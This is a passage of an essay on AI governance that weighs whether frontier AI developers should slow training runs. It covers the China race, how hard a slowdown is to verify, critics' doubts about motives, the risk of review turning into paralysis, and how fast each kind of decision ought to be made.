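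How serious Kupor's objection is depends on the size of the American lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company matched Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run, they would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. A delay of a year or two would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down.

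Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The New Indian Express cites a game-theory paper in which the country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing might do more than export controls to get China to stop racing.

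In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds the China objection less convincing. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Chinese developers who learn from American models' answers would also have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

A slowdown in AI development is harder to verify than an arms control agreement. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express points out. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, let alone how fast it is moving. A waiting period would be easier to check than a rate of progress,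 because an embedded evaluator with access to the computing logs could see which model did which work. The evaluator would still have to judge whether a project counted as safety research or as an improvement to the next model.

Voluntary delays are almost impossible for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin the run. The delay itself is probably real, though, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its S-1, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

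Critics also question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. This is a good reason not to let the leading company choose the length of a waiting period, though it doesn't show that a waiting period would fail.

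A slowdown would also delay the benefits of better models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the public could keep using today's models in the meantime.

A more basic objection is that a slowdown may be unnecessary. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, and warns that drastic measures could make things much worse. Slow adoption would give legislatures more time to deal with effects on jobs, for example. It would give less protection against accidents with unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach.

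### What slow deliberation protects

Longer deliberation exposes errors, as CAISI's second look at ChatGPT Agent did. It also gives opponents time to organise and the press time to investigate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that rapid progress could push officials into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

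Affected people also need time to take part. US agencies often allow 30 to 60 days for public comments on a proposed rule. The June order against Fable 5 skipped that step, and the security teams that lost access had no chance to explain what they used the model for. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards through a United Nations process. That would almost certainly be slower than an agreement among a few American companies, but those states would have more reason to accept the result.

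In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Whatever the mechanism, people need time to hear the arguments before they vote, or the vote will mean little.

Slow procedures also make emergency powers harder to abuse. An official who must give reasons, consult another department and face a court can't easily use a safety order to punish a company the government dislikes. Amodei would also limit the power to block models to four specified risks and require safeguards against political favouritism.

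### When review becomes paralysis

More review isn't always better. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommends at least seven committees or other oversight structures for a company using AI. If a project needs approval from four bodies in turn and each meets quarterly, it will spend an average of 180 days waiting for meetings, and any of the four can block it.

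Responsibility also blurs, because the members of each committee assume another has looked closely. If seven committees work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault, at least one will find it 52 per cent of the time. One careful reviewer with a 60 per cent chance would do better, and everyone would know whom to ask if the review went wrong.

Victor Frimpong, a business lecturer, suggests in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) that more regulation can leave organisations with less control over their AI systems, because authority becomes fragmented, committees become symbolic, outside suppliers control the technology and nobody feels able to act. He presents this as a conjecture for others to test. He has in mind organisations such as banks and hospitals, which often depend on systems they didn't build.

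The Hugging Face breach supports only part of the conjecture. Different teams at OpenAI had different pieces of the evidence, which fits fragmented authority. But no committee is known to have delayed a decision, and OpenAI controlled its own models. Dependence on suppliers may be a bigger problem for regulators, if they come to rely on AI advisers from the companies they regulate.

Requiring layers of review is most dangerous when an engineer needs to stop a training run, and much less harmful when a company wants to release a model or restart a run. The Stanford essay itself accepts that deliberate friction may suit fields such as healthcare and finance.

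### Matching the speed to the decision

The best speed for a decision depends on whether people can undo a mistake and on what happens while they wait.

| Decision | Can people undo a mistake? | Cost of waiting | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run after an alarm | Yes, usually within days | Harm may grow by the hour | A rule agreed beforehand |
| Choose which warnings to read first | Yes, by reading the others later | Serious warnings sit in a queue | AI tools, with people checking samples |
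| Shut down a public model in an emergency | Mostly, though customers lose access | Possibly severe | A quick order that lapses unless officials renew it |
| Let a new model help build its successor | Often not | Slower research and perhaps a smaller lead | A waiting period that reviewers can extend |
| Release downloadable weights | No | Lost sales and delayed benefits | Slow review, with more than one body able to refuse |
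| Ban a type of AI permanently | Only by passing another law | The danger continues until the ban takes effect | Slow deliberation, with a temporary rule in the meantime |

Waiting can also lead to deaths. Amodei wants slower AI development but faster approval of medicines, which typically takes seven to eight years. He expects AI to produce so many promising drugs that regulators will be overwhelmed. He suggests they decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of some tests. They could take their time setting that standard and then apply it quickly to each drug.

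The hardest decisions are those where a mistake is permanent and waiting is also dangerous. Suppose a company has a model that could greatly speed up its research, its reviewers need another 60 days, and a less careful foreign competitor is close behind. Better AI advisers might shorten the review, but the company would still have to choose between finishing it and using the model sooner. Governments could at least agree beforehand what evidence about a competitor would justify cutting the review short, and give that decision to someone outside the company. Otherwise the company's executives would decide for themselves that the race was too close to wait.
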